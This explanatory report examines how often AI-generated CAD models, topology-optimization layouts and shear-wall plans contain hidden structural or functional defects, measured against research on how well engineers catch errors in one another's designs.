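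A generated part that is thicker than necessary fails the comparison with the original because its stress is too low, so failing doesn't prove that a part would break. A part that passes may still be unsafe. The benchmark compares the 95th percentile of the stress values, which leaves out the most highly stressed points, where cracks often start, and it doesn't test for buckling. Singh and colleagues also had to assign the loads and materials themselves because the source files did not contain verified operating conditions.

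### Changing a dimension

The error in the flange's program shows only when someone changes the radius. Engineers routinely change dimensions, for example to thicken a part that turned out too weak, and they need the right dimension to change without affecting the others. Singh and colleagues rebuilt each generated part with several values of one dimension, and between 6% and 41% of the parts passed, depending on the model. One part generated by Gemini 3 Flash had a setting for the size of a chamfer (a bevelled edge), but all six values produced identical solids.

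GPT-6 Astra had similar problems. Zou and colleagues gave it 11 existing solids and asked for versions with editable dimensions. Five of the results were invalid. The researchers made ten changes to each of the other six, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. One of the failures was in a flanged housing that had matched the original to within about 0.06 mm on average. When the researchers increased its depth from 36 mm to 54 mm, the new material closed an existing hole. In another test, reducing the diameter of a flange made its mounting holes disappear. A reviewer who approved the first version of such a part would need to check it again after every change.

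Models are better at editing an existing part than creating one. In CADEngBench, 59% to 72% of edits succeeded. Edits succeeded in 247 of 248 cases when the design was a single independent body, but in 40% to 46% of cases when later steps joined or cut existing material or the design had several bodies.

### Designs that meet every listed requirement

Zou and colleagues at Zhejiang University gave GPT-6 Astra much more help in their tests, published in October 2026. The model ran at its highest reasoning setting and could execute code, search the web, and inspect and revise its work before finishing. Twelve of the tests started from a written description. Six descriptions gave the geometry of objects such as a heat sink and a V8 engine block. The other six gave the object's function, its operating conditions, the parts it had to connect to and the space available, but left the design to the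 model. These objects included a bench vise, a pump casing and a six-legged robot chassis.

The researchers checked each of the 12 designs against a list of 8 to 12 requirements. All 12 met every requirement, and 11 passed the checks for valid solids. Closer inspection still found serious defects in two of them.

The first was a robot gripper whose motor moves two fingers through gears and links. All 47 of its parts were valid solids, but the hole in the small gear on the motor shaft was slightly too wide, leaving 0.1 mm of clearance around the shaft, and no set screw or other fastener held the gear to it. The motor could therefore spin without reliably turning the gear.

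The other was an impeller, a wheel whose blades move a fluid. Its main blades were attached to the hub at the bottom, but a gap separated their upper inner edges from the hub, whereas the connection in the reference model is continuous. The gap removes support from the upper part of each blade, so the remaining connection probably has to resist more bending when the wheel spins.

Neither list included these connections. A person who orders a gripper assumes that the gear will be fastened to the shaft and is unlikely to list that as a requirement. Someone has to think of a requirement before it can be turned into an executable test.

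A harder test shows the value of including such a requirement. GPT-6 Astra designed a small electric helicopter with two gaps between parts that should have been connected. The links that change the angle of the rotor blades ended about 3 mm short of the swashplate, the plate that moves them, and the camera mount's motor was 2.25 mm away from the plate meant to hold it. These defects resemble the one in the gripper, but the helicopter's 12 requirements included flight control and steady camera pointing, and the design failed three of the 12.

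Geometric validity does not guarantee function, or the reverse. The gripper consisted entirely of valid solids but could not reliably grip. In a repeat test without web search, a cylinder head met all 12 functional requirements but was an invalid solid because boundary lines on two of its faces touched where they should not. Functional flaws are more likely to reach a reviewer, because software can find an invalid solid without knowing what the object is for, while finding a loose gear requires knowing that it has to transmit a turning force.

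The functional scores also depend on calculations. For a bracket that holds a motor and a screw in line, the calculated displacement was 0.0033 mm, well below the 0.05 mm limit. Zou and colleagues caution that such results hold only for the loads, materials and support conditions in the calculation. If the calculation treats an end as fixed when it can actually tilt, the result can be as misleading as in the earlier beam example.

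Twelve hand-picked cases cannot establish a failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, 12 successes out of 12 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. The researchers also ran each case only once under each set of conditions. In a separate test with engineering drawings, GPT-6 Astra left two small holes out of a bracket when it had all the dimensions, but included them when the researchers removed most of the dimensions. Less information should not have helped, so the difference may be due to chance.

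The reference designs for the written descriptions were publicly available, and the model could search the web. Access to similar designs might have helped, but it can't fully explain the results. When the researchers repeated four of the complex cases without web search, all four again met their listed requirements, although only two were valid.

### Parts that have to fit together

An assembly can fail even if each of its parts looks right, because a small error in one part can keep it from fitting the next. Zou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra drawings of five single parts and three assemblies. In six of the eight cases, every part was a valid solid.

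The simplest assembly, a sliding mechanism with four parts, fitted together. In the second, a vise with 11 parts, dimensional errors made some parts overlap, although every part was valid and the overall shape was close to the reference. The third, a six-cylinder engine with 28 part models, could not be assembled because some parts lacked the holes for pipes and connectors. Three of its parts were also invalid. In one engine drawing, the number 6 was upside down, and GPT-6 Astra made the head of a hexagonal part 9 mm thick instead of 6 mm.

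One of the single parts, an engine block, was a valid solid, and its main shape and hole layout were broadly right. But some holes that should have passed through the block ended inside it, and some wall thicknesses and cavity depths were wrong. Most of these errors would be hard to see from outside.

A connection also has to allow the right movement. Singh and colleagues tested this by showing the eight older models 120 pairs of parts and asking which surfaces meet and what kind of joint connects them. The models identified the right pair of surfaces in 542 of their 960 first answers, but only 143 of those answers also had the right kind of joint and assigned the surfaces to the right parts. Of the 960, 110 (11.5%) also passed further checks of the joint's position and movement.

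This test probably understates how many answers would work in practice, since two parts can often be joined in more than one way. But a wrong joint can still be a serious error. For example, a pin that should turn and slide in a slot can't slide if the designer treats it as a simple hinge.

*MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer models on the same 106 designs, including chairs, tables and card holders. For each design, the model received a written specification and a list of the components and their connections, then wrote a CadQuery program in a single pass. The five checks cover whether the program runs, the solids are valid and do not overlap, the right components are present, the components connect correctly, and the object appears able to do its job. The counts below are again calculated from percentages.

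| Model | Programs that ran | Passed all five checks | Ran but failed | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 2 | 37 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 24 | 45 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 25 | 56 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 37 | 45 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 105 | 61 | 44 | 42% |

GPT-6 Astra passed all five checks on 57.55% of the designs, far more than any other model. It had almost no visible failures, with only one program that failed to run, but 44 of its designs ran and failed another check, about as many as for GPT-5.5 and more than for GPT-4o. For the same number of requests, a reviewer would therefore see about as many faulty designs as with GPT-5.5, though they would be a smaller share of the designs that ran. The comparison is not entirely even, because GPT-6 Astra ran through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the other models ran through a different service.

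GPT-6 Astra generated components more accurately than the connections between them. Dong and colleagues score each by combining the share of required items that are present with the share of generated items that are correct. GPT-6 Astra scored 90 out of 100 for components and 86 for connecting the right components, but 74 when the type of connection also had to be right.

Even a connection of the right type may not fit. In the rectangular joints that the software could measure, the clearance in GPT-6 Astra's designs differed from the reference by 0.33 mm on average. If a peg needs a total clearance of 0.2 mm, 0.33 mm too little would make the peg larger than its hole, and 0.33 mm too much would make the joint loose. GPT-5.5 had the second-best score for connection types but the largest average clearance error, at 0.48 mm. In some of its designs, the holes were close to the reference diameter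 but too shallow, which would leave less material for a screw to grip.

The MUSE results do not show how many of the objects would be strong enough or possible to make. The specifications name a manufacturing method, such as milling, 3D printing or laser cutting, but none of the five checks tests whether that method would work. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, judged from drawings whether each object looked useful and stable. On 20 designs, the scores of three such models agreed fairly well with human raters' scores (correlations between 0.77 and 0.84). But the raters also judged from images, and nobody has built the reference designs.

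### How well GPT-6 Astra corrects its own designs

The models in MUSE and CADEngBench had one attempt, but in practice an engineer would probably let a model inspect and improve its work. Zou and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra do this, and it averaged four iterations in the 12 tests with written descriptions.

The first version of the V8 engine block met only one of its 12 requirements. In early versions, the spaces for cooling water opened into a central recess, and some of the long internal passages were blocked. GPT-6 Astra corrected both problems, and the final block met all 12 requirements. The model also adjusted several parts of the bench vise designed from a written description so that they no longer collided when the jaws moved.

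Other revisions made the design worse. As GPT-6 Astra reconstructed another engine block from an existing solid without web search, the average distance between the surfaces of its CAD model and those of the original rose from 2.6 mm to 5.9 mm before falling to 1.6 mm. The final CAD model was still invalid. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-6 Astra has difficulty finding the source of an error and predicting what else a correction will change. For example, moving one hole can change the thickness of a wall or block a nearby passage.

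GPT-6 Astra also makes mistakes when it interprets geometry, which may limit its ability to check its own parts. In a separate test, it had to identify the holes, slots and other features of six existing CAD models and was fully correct on three. On the most complex one, it counted two holes as one and mistook the outside of a cylinder for a hole.

The process is also slow. Generating complex designs from written descriptions took 97.5 minutes on average, and the longest run in the study, a robot chassis reconstructed from images, took 3 hours and 41 minutes. The gripper still had a loose gear after several revisions, even though a long series of checks and corrections can make a design seem more trustworthy.

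Improvement on one measure can also hide a failure on another. GPT-6 Astra reduced the average surface error of a lathe chuck from 1.13 mm to 0.42 mm, but the result still contained an invalid solid and 371 faces that belonged to no solid. A seven-cylinder aircraft engine went from meeting two of its 12 requirements to meeting all 12, but nine of its 394 solids were still invalid, including the main connecting rod and all seven intake pipes.

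## Errors in layouts generated as images

Some generators draw a structure directly instead of writing a program for it. They divide the available space into a grid and make each cell solid or empty, much as an image generator colours pixels. In three dimensions, the cells are small cubes called voxels. Each cell can serve as one element in FEA, so researchers can measure how stiff a generated layout would be, as well as how closely it resembles a good one.

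### How the generators work

Most of these generators learn from the results of topology optimization, a method for deciding where to put a limited amount of material. The engineer specifies the space, the supports, the loads and the volume fraction, which is the share of the space that material may fill. The software typically starts with the material spread evenly, runs an FEA, shifts material to where it adds the most stiffness, and repeats.

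The usual aim is to minimize compliance, a measure of how much a structure gives way under its loads:

C = FᵀU

F lists the forces on the corners of the cells, and U lists how far those corners move. The compliance, FᵀU, is the sum of each force multiplied by the movement in its direction. If a single force of 10 kN moves its point of contact by 2 mm, the compliance is 10,000 N × 0.002 m = 20 joules. A structure with low compliance is stiff, but it may still break, because the formula includes no limit on stress and no test for buckling.

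A trained generator skips most of the repeated analysis. *TopologyGAN* (Nie, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses an adversarial network, in which a generator draws layouts and a discriminator tries to tell them apart from optimized ones. Training also penalizes the generator for pixels that differ from the optimized layout and for using the wrong total amount of material. Nothing in the training requires the solid pixels to form one connected piece, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge.

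Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in small steps. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (Mazé and Ahmed, 2022) introduced a diffusion model called TopoDiff. Two additional networks can guide its steps, one by predicting the compliance of the emerging layout and the other by estimating whether the layout contains disconnected material.

### One missing pixel

The left-hand layout below hangs from a ceiling along its top row, and a load of 1 pulls down on its bottom row. The middle layout is missing a pixel at the edge of the upper block, and the right-hand layout is missing one in the narrow link.

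```
Original      Edge pixel missing    Link pixel missing
..###...      ..###...              ..###...
..###...      ..##....              ..###...
..###...      ..###...              ..###...
...#....      ...#....              ...#....
...#....      ...#....              ........
..###...      ..###...              ..###...
..###...      ..###...              ..###...
..###...      ..###...              ..###...
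```

Both faulty layouts match the original on 63 of 64 pixels, or 98.4%. Suppose that one solid pixel stretches by 1 unit under a load of 1, and that the pixels in a row share the load equally. A row of three then stretches by 1/3. The original has six rows of three and two rows of one:

U = 6 × 1/3 + 2 × 1 = 4, so C = 1 × 4 = 4

Without the edge pixel, one row stretches by 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the compliance rises by about 4% to 4.17. Without the link pixel, the lower block falls.

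A solver may still return a number for the broken layout, because programs often give empty cells a tiny stiffness to keep the equations solvable. *OAT3D* (Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, 2026) uses a billionth of the stiffness of solid material. With that value, the eight empty cells in the broken row stretch by 125 million units. The compliance error, the difference from the reference compliance divided by the reference, is then about 3 billion percent.

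An average pixel error would hide such a break. On TopologyGAN's grid of 64 by 128 cells, one missing pixel adds 0.00012 to the mean error. The model's mean error on problems with unfamiliar supports was 0.070, equivalent to about 570 completely wrong pixels. *Optimize Any Topology* (Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues, 2025) shows a generated layout that looks very similar to the optimized one but fails because material is misplaced at the supports.

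### Early results for TopologyGAN and TopoDiff

Nie and colleagues judged TopologyGAN by its pixel, volume and compliance errors, but did not count disconnected layouts. Mazé and Ahmed dropped pixel error as a final measure and used compliance error, volume error (the relative difference from the prescribed amount of material) and two yes-or-no checks. One check is for floating material, meaning solid pixels disconnected from the rest of the structure. The other is for load violation, meaning a load applied where there is no material.

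The comparison of both models used 1,800 problems with support arrangements from the training data and 1,000 problems that each used one of five new arrangements. The table gives the results for TopoDiff with guidance.

| Measure | TopologyGAN, familiar supports | TopoDiff, familiar supports | TopologyGAN, new supports | TopoDiff, new supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean compliance error | 48.5% | 4.4% | 143.1% | 18.4% |
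| Median compliance error | 2.1% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| Layouts with compliance error above 30% | 10.1% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 8.1% |
| Mean volume error | 11.9% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 1.8% |
| Layouts with floating material | 46.8% | 5.5% | 67.9% | 6.2% |

TopologyGAN's typical layout was almost as stiff as the optimized one, but the mean error across all its layouts was nearly 50%. For the mean to be that high, the worst tenth must have had an average error of more than 200%. An engineer needs to know what share of the layouts have large errors, which neither the mean nor the median shows.

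Nearly half of TopologyGAN's layouts on familiar supports had floating material, but the median compliance error was only 2.1%. A loose fragment that carries no load wastes material without necessarily making the structure more flexible. If the load is applied to the fragment, however, the structure fails completely.

Neither model produced any load violations, and *Diffusing the Optimal Topology* (2023) later found none in any model it tested. Checking for load violations is a weak safeguard, because the broken layout in the example above also has material where the load acts and would pass the check.

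Guidance reduced TopoDiff's floating material from 6.6% to 5.5% on familiar supports and from 7.5% to 6.2% on new ones. The effect may have been modest partly because the network that detects floating material was 98.8% accurate on nearly finished layouts but only 54.6% accurate on very noisy ones.

Later diffusion models have not eliminated the problem. *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (2025) reports floating material in 7.4% of layouts, a slightly higher rate than guided TopoDiff's. *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025) uses human preferences to steer TopoDiff away from floating fragments and detached supports. Its case studies show clear improvements, but they are selected cases and do not give a failure rate.

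### Failure rates on more varied problems

The TopoDiff benchmark has one load per problem and only a few dozen support arrangements. OAT, a generator by Heyrani Nobari and colleagues, reached a mean compliance error of 1.74% on it without training specific to that benchmark. They then tested OAT on 5,000 problems with random shapes, supports and loads, including loads inside the design space. In this test, 39.2% of the layouts failed, meaning their compliance was more than double that of the optimized reference.

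The mean compliance error on these random problems was 8.2%, but that average excludes failed layouts, so a reader who saw only this figure could easily conclude that OAT nearly always produces a usable layout. *TopoMamba* (2026), which presents a more recent generator, also reports mean and median compliance errors, which are hard to interpret without the share of failed layouts.

Chen and colleagues extended the approach to three dimensions and trained OAT3D on 501,865 optimized structures. On 2,000 test problems, 42.4% of its layouts failed. They also count a layout as a failure if the solver cannot analyse it or if its volume fraction is more than 10 percentage points too high. Among the layouts that passed, the mean compliance error was 32%.

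These rates don't measure how many designs are flawed, because a bracket with twice the compliance of the stiffest known design may be adequate for its purpose, and one equally stiff as that design may still crack or buckle.

The references also have defects. Chen and colleagues ran a conventional optimizer 1,215,881 times on random problems and discarded the 260,559 results (21%) that had ten or more disconnected pieces. A reference they kept can therefore still contain several disconnected pieces.

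### Failures with an intact load path

Chen and colleagues also classed a load path as intact if at least 90% of the applied force acted on material that the supports held in place. Their percentages imply that about 790 of OAT3D's roughly 845 failed layouts had an intact load path but were still more than twice as flexible as the reference.

The older model NITO-3D, retrained on the same data and enlarged to a similar size, failed on 87% of the problems. About half of its failures had a partial or missing load path, compared with about 7% of OAT3D's. OAT3D is the better generator, but a reviewer who looks for gaps would miss most of its failures. Finding them requires a stiffness calculation, because a member slightly too thin or badly placed can look reasonable.

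Failures were most common in light structures. OAT3D failed on 72% of problems with a volume fraction between 5% and 10%, but on 25% of those between 20% and 30%. A structure with little material has fewer alternative load paths if one member is wrong. The failure rate also rose from 21% with one loaded region to 65% with seven or more, and most real structures carry several loads.

### Choosing among layouts and optimizing them further

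Generators can produce several layouts for the same problem, and finite element analysis (FEA) can be used to pick the one with the lowest compliance. A conventional optimizer can then improve that layout in a few steps, compared with the 200 to 500 steps that a full optimization takes, according to Heyrani Nobari and colleagues. The table shows the share of problems that still failed. The optimizer started from a single layout for OAT and from the better of two for OAT3D.

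| Procedure | OAT | OAT3D |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| Best of 2 | 33.0% | 34.8% |
| Best of 32 | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 5 optimizer steps | 22.1% | 18.4% |
| 10 optimizer steps | 15.9% | 6.5% |
| 15 optimizer steps | – | 3.4% |

For OAT3D, ten optimizer steps removed far more failures than generating 30 extra layouts. After 15 steps, the mean compliance error of the layouts that passed had fallen to 1.2%. The optimizer can make these corrections because, unlike the generator, it calculates how each change affects stiffness.

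OAT3D generates a layout in 1.2 seconds, about 45 times faster than full optimization, which takes 54.9 seconds on the same hardware. Generating two layouts, analysing both and correcting the better one with 15 optimizer steps takes 19.2 seconds. This is less than three times faster than full optimization and uses up about a third of the time the generator saves. Without these extra steps, the failure rate is about 42%.

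### Problems unlike the training data

A generator can fail differently on problems outside its training data. *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) describes a model that used too much material when the prescribed volume fraction was below 0.3 and too little when it was above 0.5. The overfilled layouts were stiffer than the optimizer's reference layouts, so their compliance errors were negative. Someone who looked only at compliance would think these layouts were better than the optimizer's, even though they exceeded the material limit.

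The same paper tests a load in the middle of the space, although all the training loads were on the edge. It shows only one example, too few to establish how often the model would fail on such loads. Mazé and Ahmed's harder test changed the supports but not the kinds of load.

Chen and colleagues tested OAT3D on 2,000 problems from the NITO-3D dataset, which has coarser grids and mostly higher volume fractions than OAT3D's training data. When OAT3D generated one layout per problem, 40.4% failed, most often because they used too much material. Choosing the stiffest of eight layouts raised the failure rate to 47.1%, because the stiffest layout tended to have extra material. Compliance failures fell from 14.6% to 6.7%, but volume failures rose from 26.2% to 40.5%.

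They then doubled the grid's resolution in each direction, which brought the number of voxels into the range of the training data. The failure rate with one layout fell to 26.7%, and after five optimizer steps none of the 2,000 layouts failed. The loads and supports stayed the same, so much of the original failure rate came from the grid rather than the structural problem.

### Floor plans with shear walls

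Researchers have also trained image generators on building plans with shear walls. These stiff walls, usually made of reinforced concrete, resist sideways forces from wind and earthquakes. *Constructing a personalized AI assistant for shear wall layout using Stable Diffusion* (2023) notes that arranging these walls often takes years of experience and repeated trial and error.

StructGAN was the first adversarial network for this task, according to *DDIM sampling for Generative AIBIM, a faster intelligent structural design framework* (2024). StructGAN-PHY and StructGAN-AE followed. The 2024 paper criticizes the visual quality of the layouts from all three, but a clearer image of the walls is not evidence that they would withstand an earthquake. The paper builds on *Generative AIBIM* (2023), a design process that combines generative AI with building information modelling, the use of a shared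 digital model of a building.

If a floor is 20 m long and has a shear wall across each end, a sideways force of 600 kN acting parallel to the walls through the middle of the floor puts 300 kN on each wall. If a generated plan puts one of the walls in the middle of the floor instead, the force acts in line with that wall. Unless other walls resist twisting, the middle wall then has to resist all 600 kN, twice as much as before, and the end wall resists none.

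The two plans differ over 2 m² of a 300 m² floor, so they match on 99.3% of their area. The misplaced wall is as straight and sharply drawn as the correct one. Until someone builds an analysis model from the plan, an engineer has to notice the uneven arrangement by eye.

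## How well engineers find errors in other engineers' designs

Research on how well engineers check one another's designs gives a baseline for how often reviewers would notice an error, such as a misplaced wall, in an AI-generated design. These checks matter because, as Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) explain in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, the safety factors in design standards do not allow for human error. A generous margin may happen to absorb a mistake, but it does not limit how large a mistake can be.

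Ren and colleagues report that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error, including errors made during construction. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) puts the share of failures caused by design errors at 10% to 60%.

### Kinds of check

Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, distinguish three kinds of checking. In self-checking, designers review their own work. In independent detailed checking, another engineer works through the calculations. Overview checking is quicker because the checker only considers whether the main results are reasonable for that kind of structure.

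The Eurocodes, the European design standards, classify checks by who does them. Ren and colleagues list the levels as self-checking, normal supervision and third-party checking, and the choice depends on the project and how reliable the structure has to be. Normal supervision means someone other than the designer checks the work, usually a senior colleague. In third-party checking, the checker comes from another organization. The levels do not specify how thorough the check is, so a third-party reviewer could repeat the whole analysis or only skim the results.

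The checking method also affects which errors an engineer finds. An engineer who follows someone else's calculation line by line can find arithmetic errors but may easily accept a wrong support condition, like the one in the earlier beam example. Recalculating from the drawings takes longer but gives a better chance of noticing such a mistake, unless the checker makes the same wrong assumption as the designer.

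### The Australian surveys

Melchers and Stewart did much of the early research on checking in Australia in the 1980s. To study independent checks, they gave practising engineers a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame that contained several deliberate errors. They examined whether the engineers' success in finding errors varied with the size of each error, its effect on the finished design, and the time spent checking.

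A small error can affect a design more than a large one. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so using 36 m/s instead of 40 m/s in a calculation makes the speed 10% too low but the pressure 19% too low. A 50% error in a minor load might change the design less. A checker who finds the most obvious errors may therefore miss the most dangerous ones.

The researchers surveyed practising engineers separately about overview checks. The data on self-checking came from a reassessment of undergraduates' exam answers, so it is weaker evidence of how well experienced designers check their own work.

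No detection rate measured in these surveys has become a standard reference. The abstract of *Checking Models in Structural Design* describes the survey data as limited and the results as preliminary. It lists error size, time and experience as factors in the proposed models but omits the number of engineers who took part, the share of errors they found, and how much each factor mattered. Ren and colleagues also give no measured rate in their discussion of checking.

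The surveys did cast doubt on the simple formulas that researchers were using at the time. Ren and colleagues mention one by Kupfer and Rackwitz, who modelled error detection with an exponential distribution of checking time. In its usual form, the probability of finding an error within time t is:

P = 1 − e^(−kt)

The constant k describes how quickly the checker finds errors. If the checker has a 50% chance of finding a particular error in the first hour, the chance of having found it is 75% after two hours and 87.5% after three. The Australian results suggested that such models were too simple. One weakness is that the formula makes detection almost certain if the checker has enough time. An engineer who wrongly believes that a beam's ends are fixed could reread the calculation all day without finding the error.

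### Simulated checks

Because researchers cannot plant errors in real buildings, much of the later work simulates designers and checkers on a computer. Stewart divided the design of a reinforced concrete beam into 11 steps, such as reading a value from a table or calculating the required depth. A program then simulated the design many times, drawing a random number at each step to determine whether the designer made an error and, if so, how large it was.

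The error rates came partly from measurements of people. Engineering students made errors in about 1.3% of both one-step calculations and table look-ups. Professional engineers misread the relevant type of design chart about 2% of the time. The error rate for calculations rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which gives 7.7% for six steps.

The simulated designer also checked whether the results were reasonable. If a result fell outside set limits, the designer repeated the last step, then several earlier steps, and finally the whole design if necessary. The table gives the errors per 1,000 designs for a 10 m beam, calculated from Stewart's published averages.

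| Kind of step | Errors made | Errors left after self-checking | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Reading a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a list | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| All steps | 285 | 76 | 73% |

Self-checking removed most calculation errors because a misplaced decimal point often produces an absurd result. It was much less effective at removing table look-up errors, because a designer who reads the wrong row usually gets a value close to the right one. Table look-ups caused less than a fifth of the original errors but nearly half of those that remained, so a larger share of the remaining errors were plausible.

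The 73% detection rate comes from a simulation rather than from measurement, and Stewart chose the limits himself. For the beam's depth, he set them at 50% below and 50% above the correct value, so the simulated designer had a rough idea of the right answer but accepted large deviations from it.

Even a few remaining errors greatly increased the risk of failure. The share of designs without errors rose from 86% to 93% after self-checking. The calculated failure probability was about 0.9 in 1,000 for error-free designs, 45 in 1,000 for designs with one error and 120 in 1,000 for designs with two. Designs with a single error account for about two thirds of the total failure probability because they were much more common than designs with multiple errors, although Stewart emphasizes the danger of the latter. The average across all designs was 4.5 in 1,000, nearly five times the figure for error-free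 designs.

The simulation covers only slips, which are unconscious errors such as a wrong digit. Stewart distinguishes these from mistakes, which result from a deliberate decision, such as choosing an unsuitable combination of loads. Using the formula for the wrong kind of beam would usually be a mistake. The simulated designer accepts a result once a repeated calculation agrees with it. In practice, repeating a calculation would not reveal a mistaken assumption, because the answer would be the same every time.

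### An efficiency of 0.6 to 0.9

Another simulation result comes from Stewart and Melchers, who concluded that checking improves structural reliability most effectively when its efficiency is between 0.6 and 0.9. Ren and colleagues explain that this result comes from a simple linear model in which checking efficiency is an input, so the range is not a measured detection rate.

Stewart's 10 m beam can illustrate how such a model works. Design errors add about 3.6 failures per 1,000 to the 0.9 that would occur anyway. A further check that removed 60% of the added risk would reduce the total from 4.5 to 2.3 per 1,000, and one that removed 90% would reduce it to 1.3. The calculation shows how useful a check would be at an assumed efficiency, but it provides no evidence that engineers find 60% or 90% of errors.

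*Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) simulates the design of a concrete beam in a Dutch office building. Without any check, 78% of the simulated designs were free of errors. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and an additional check by a superior raised it to 89%.

The superior's check reduced the share of designs that still contained errors from 15% to 11%, so it corrected only about a quarter of them. But it removed nearly all of the errors that left far too little reinforcing steel in the top of the beam. In the paper's four comparisons, the failure probability fell by a factor of about three to five. *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (De Haan, 2012), the thesis on which the paper is based, reports a somewhat smaller factor, 2.4 to 4. A check can therefore find a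 minority of the flawed designs and still prevent most failures if it finds the worst ones.

Experience made less difference than supervision. An experienced designer produced error-free designs 92% of the time, compared with 89% for an inexperienced one, but made no fewer severe errors. For a beam in a frame, the failure probability was 0.4 in 1,000 for an inexperienced designer with a supervisor and 1.1 in 1,000 for an experienced designer who relied on self-checking alone. De Haan and colleagues note that the design was fairly simple and that a more complicated one would give different results. They also regard the underlying error probabilities as quite subjective, so the figures are useful only for comparing simulated procedures.

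### How engineers found real errors

Interviews with working engineers are a better source on how they find errors, but they don't measure how many errors engineers miss. *Quick Methods for Finding Errors in Structural Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2006) describes interviews with 35 structural engineers from nine firms. Their experience ranged from less than one year to 55 years, with a median of eight. The engineers recalled 67 cases in which someone had found an unreasonable result, and gave another 20 examples of common problems and how they would find them.

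| How the engineers found the error | Cases and examples |
|---|---|
| Comparing two calculations, programs or conditions | 23 |
| Recognizing a difference from previous projects | 22 |
| Discovering it during or after construction | 14 |
| Using a rule of thumb for member sizes | 7 |
| Tracing the load path | 5 |
| Other methods, many of them procedural | 14 |
| Could not recall | 2 |

Sixteen percent of these cases and examples came to light during or after construction. This is not a reliable estimate of the share of errors that reviewers missed, because the interviews could not include errors that nobody had found, and engineers probably remember expensive errors better than trivial ones. Hanson's later article, *Blinded by the Byte*, reports that nearly a fifth of 71 specific errors came to light in the field. The shares probably differ because the earlier total includes the 20 general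 examples.

In 28 of the 67 specific cases, engineers had found errors in their own work. In the other 39, they had found a colleague's error or a colleague had found theirs. Hanson takes this as clear support for having a second person look at every design. But he also notes that many of the engineers spent much of their time reviewing other people's work, and that people may be reluctant to describe their own mistakes. These numbers are therefore not evidence that a second person finds more errors than the designer. *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2021), a fuller analysis of the interviews, concludes that designers should share responsibility for quality control with reviewers.

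Hanson also compiled ten quick checks from the interviews. Several would work on the generated frames described earlier. One is to add up the vertical support forces and compare the total with the expected weight. This would reveal the missing beam load in the plane frame, because the supports would carry 480 kN instead of 540 kN.

The sum would not reveal the unconnected bays in the frame, because all of the load would still reach the ground and the horizontal forces would still add up to the correct 150 kN. A more useful check for that error, also from Hanson's list, is to look at the deflected shape, an exaggerated picture of how the structure moves under load. It would show the left-hand bay leaning while its neighbours hardly moved.

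The undersized beam in the earlier example passes several of these checks. Its support forces add up to the correct 120 kN, and its calculated deflection is within the limit. Its depth of 240 mm also looks reasonable, because Hanson's rule of thumb is that a steel beam should be about one twenty-fourth as deep as its span, or 250 mm for a span of 6 m. A diagram of the bending moments would reveal the error, since it would show large moments at the ends, where a simply supported beam has none. Comparing the connection details with the analysis would also reveal it.

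Hanson later wrote a multiple-choice test in which people pick the most reasonable of several results and justify their choice. Practising engineers chose correctly almost twice as often as students who had taken a traditional course. Students who had learned how to evaluate results came much closer to the engineers, and those in an advanced elective course justified their choices better than the engineers did. This suggests that people can learn part of the skill without decades of practice. But choosing among given answers is easier than finding an error in a full set of calculations without being told there is one.

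### Different answers to the same problem

Researchers need to know the right answer to count errors. In *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings* (Fröderberg and Thelandersson, 2015), 16 Swedish structural engineers worked on the same five-storey concrete building. They checked the structure, calculated its stability, and did a load takedown, which means adding up the loads floor by floor to find how much each column carries. Although the task was relatively well defined, the highest load they calculated for one column was three times the lowest.

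Some differences can arise from ordinary assumptions. If a floor spans two equal bays and rests on three lines of columns, an engineer who treats it as two separate beams will calculate that the middle column carries half of the load on each bay. An engineer who treats it as one continuous beam will calculate a load 25% higher for that column. Both simplifications are common. One such choice cannot explain the whole range, because it would take about five differences of this size, all in the same direction, to produce a factor of three.

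The highest and lowest answers differed by a factor of three, but those of the other 14 engineers may have been much closer together. The task was also a preliminary design, and engineers usually have less information at that stage than for a final design. Even so, a reviewer cannot call a design wrong just because an independent calculation gives a different number. The reviewer has to trace the difference to its source and decide whether the designer's assumption is acceptable for that building.

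No fixed tolerance can replace that judgement. A reviewer who rejected every load that differed from their own by more than 25% would probably reject many acceptable designs, while one who accepted anything within a factor of three would approve the undersized beam, whose calculated moment was two thirds of the true one. A reviewer can use a narrow tolerance only once both calculations assume the same loads, supports and connections.

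On a real project, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a design contains a structural flaw, and the flaw's detection rate would then depend on whose definition was used. Experiments with seeded errors avoid this difficulty because the researchers know which values they changed. The frame tests in earlier sections also had clear answers because their descriptions specified the assumptions that reviewers might otherwise dispute.

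Engineers also interpret the same written rules differently. STRUCTURE magazine (2014) reports that engineers in American trial designs, with results published in 2001, applied a building code's seismic provisions inconsistently, especially if they came from regions where earthquakes are not a major concern. *Structural design and design checking* reports that Australian research on human error identified parts of design codes that practitioners tend to misinterpret. A reviewer who misreads a rule the same way the designer did will confirm the error.

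### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami collapsed after an independent firm had reviewed its design. It fell on eight vehicles, killing six people and injuring ten.

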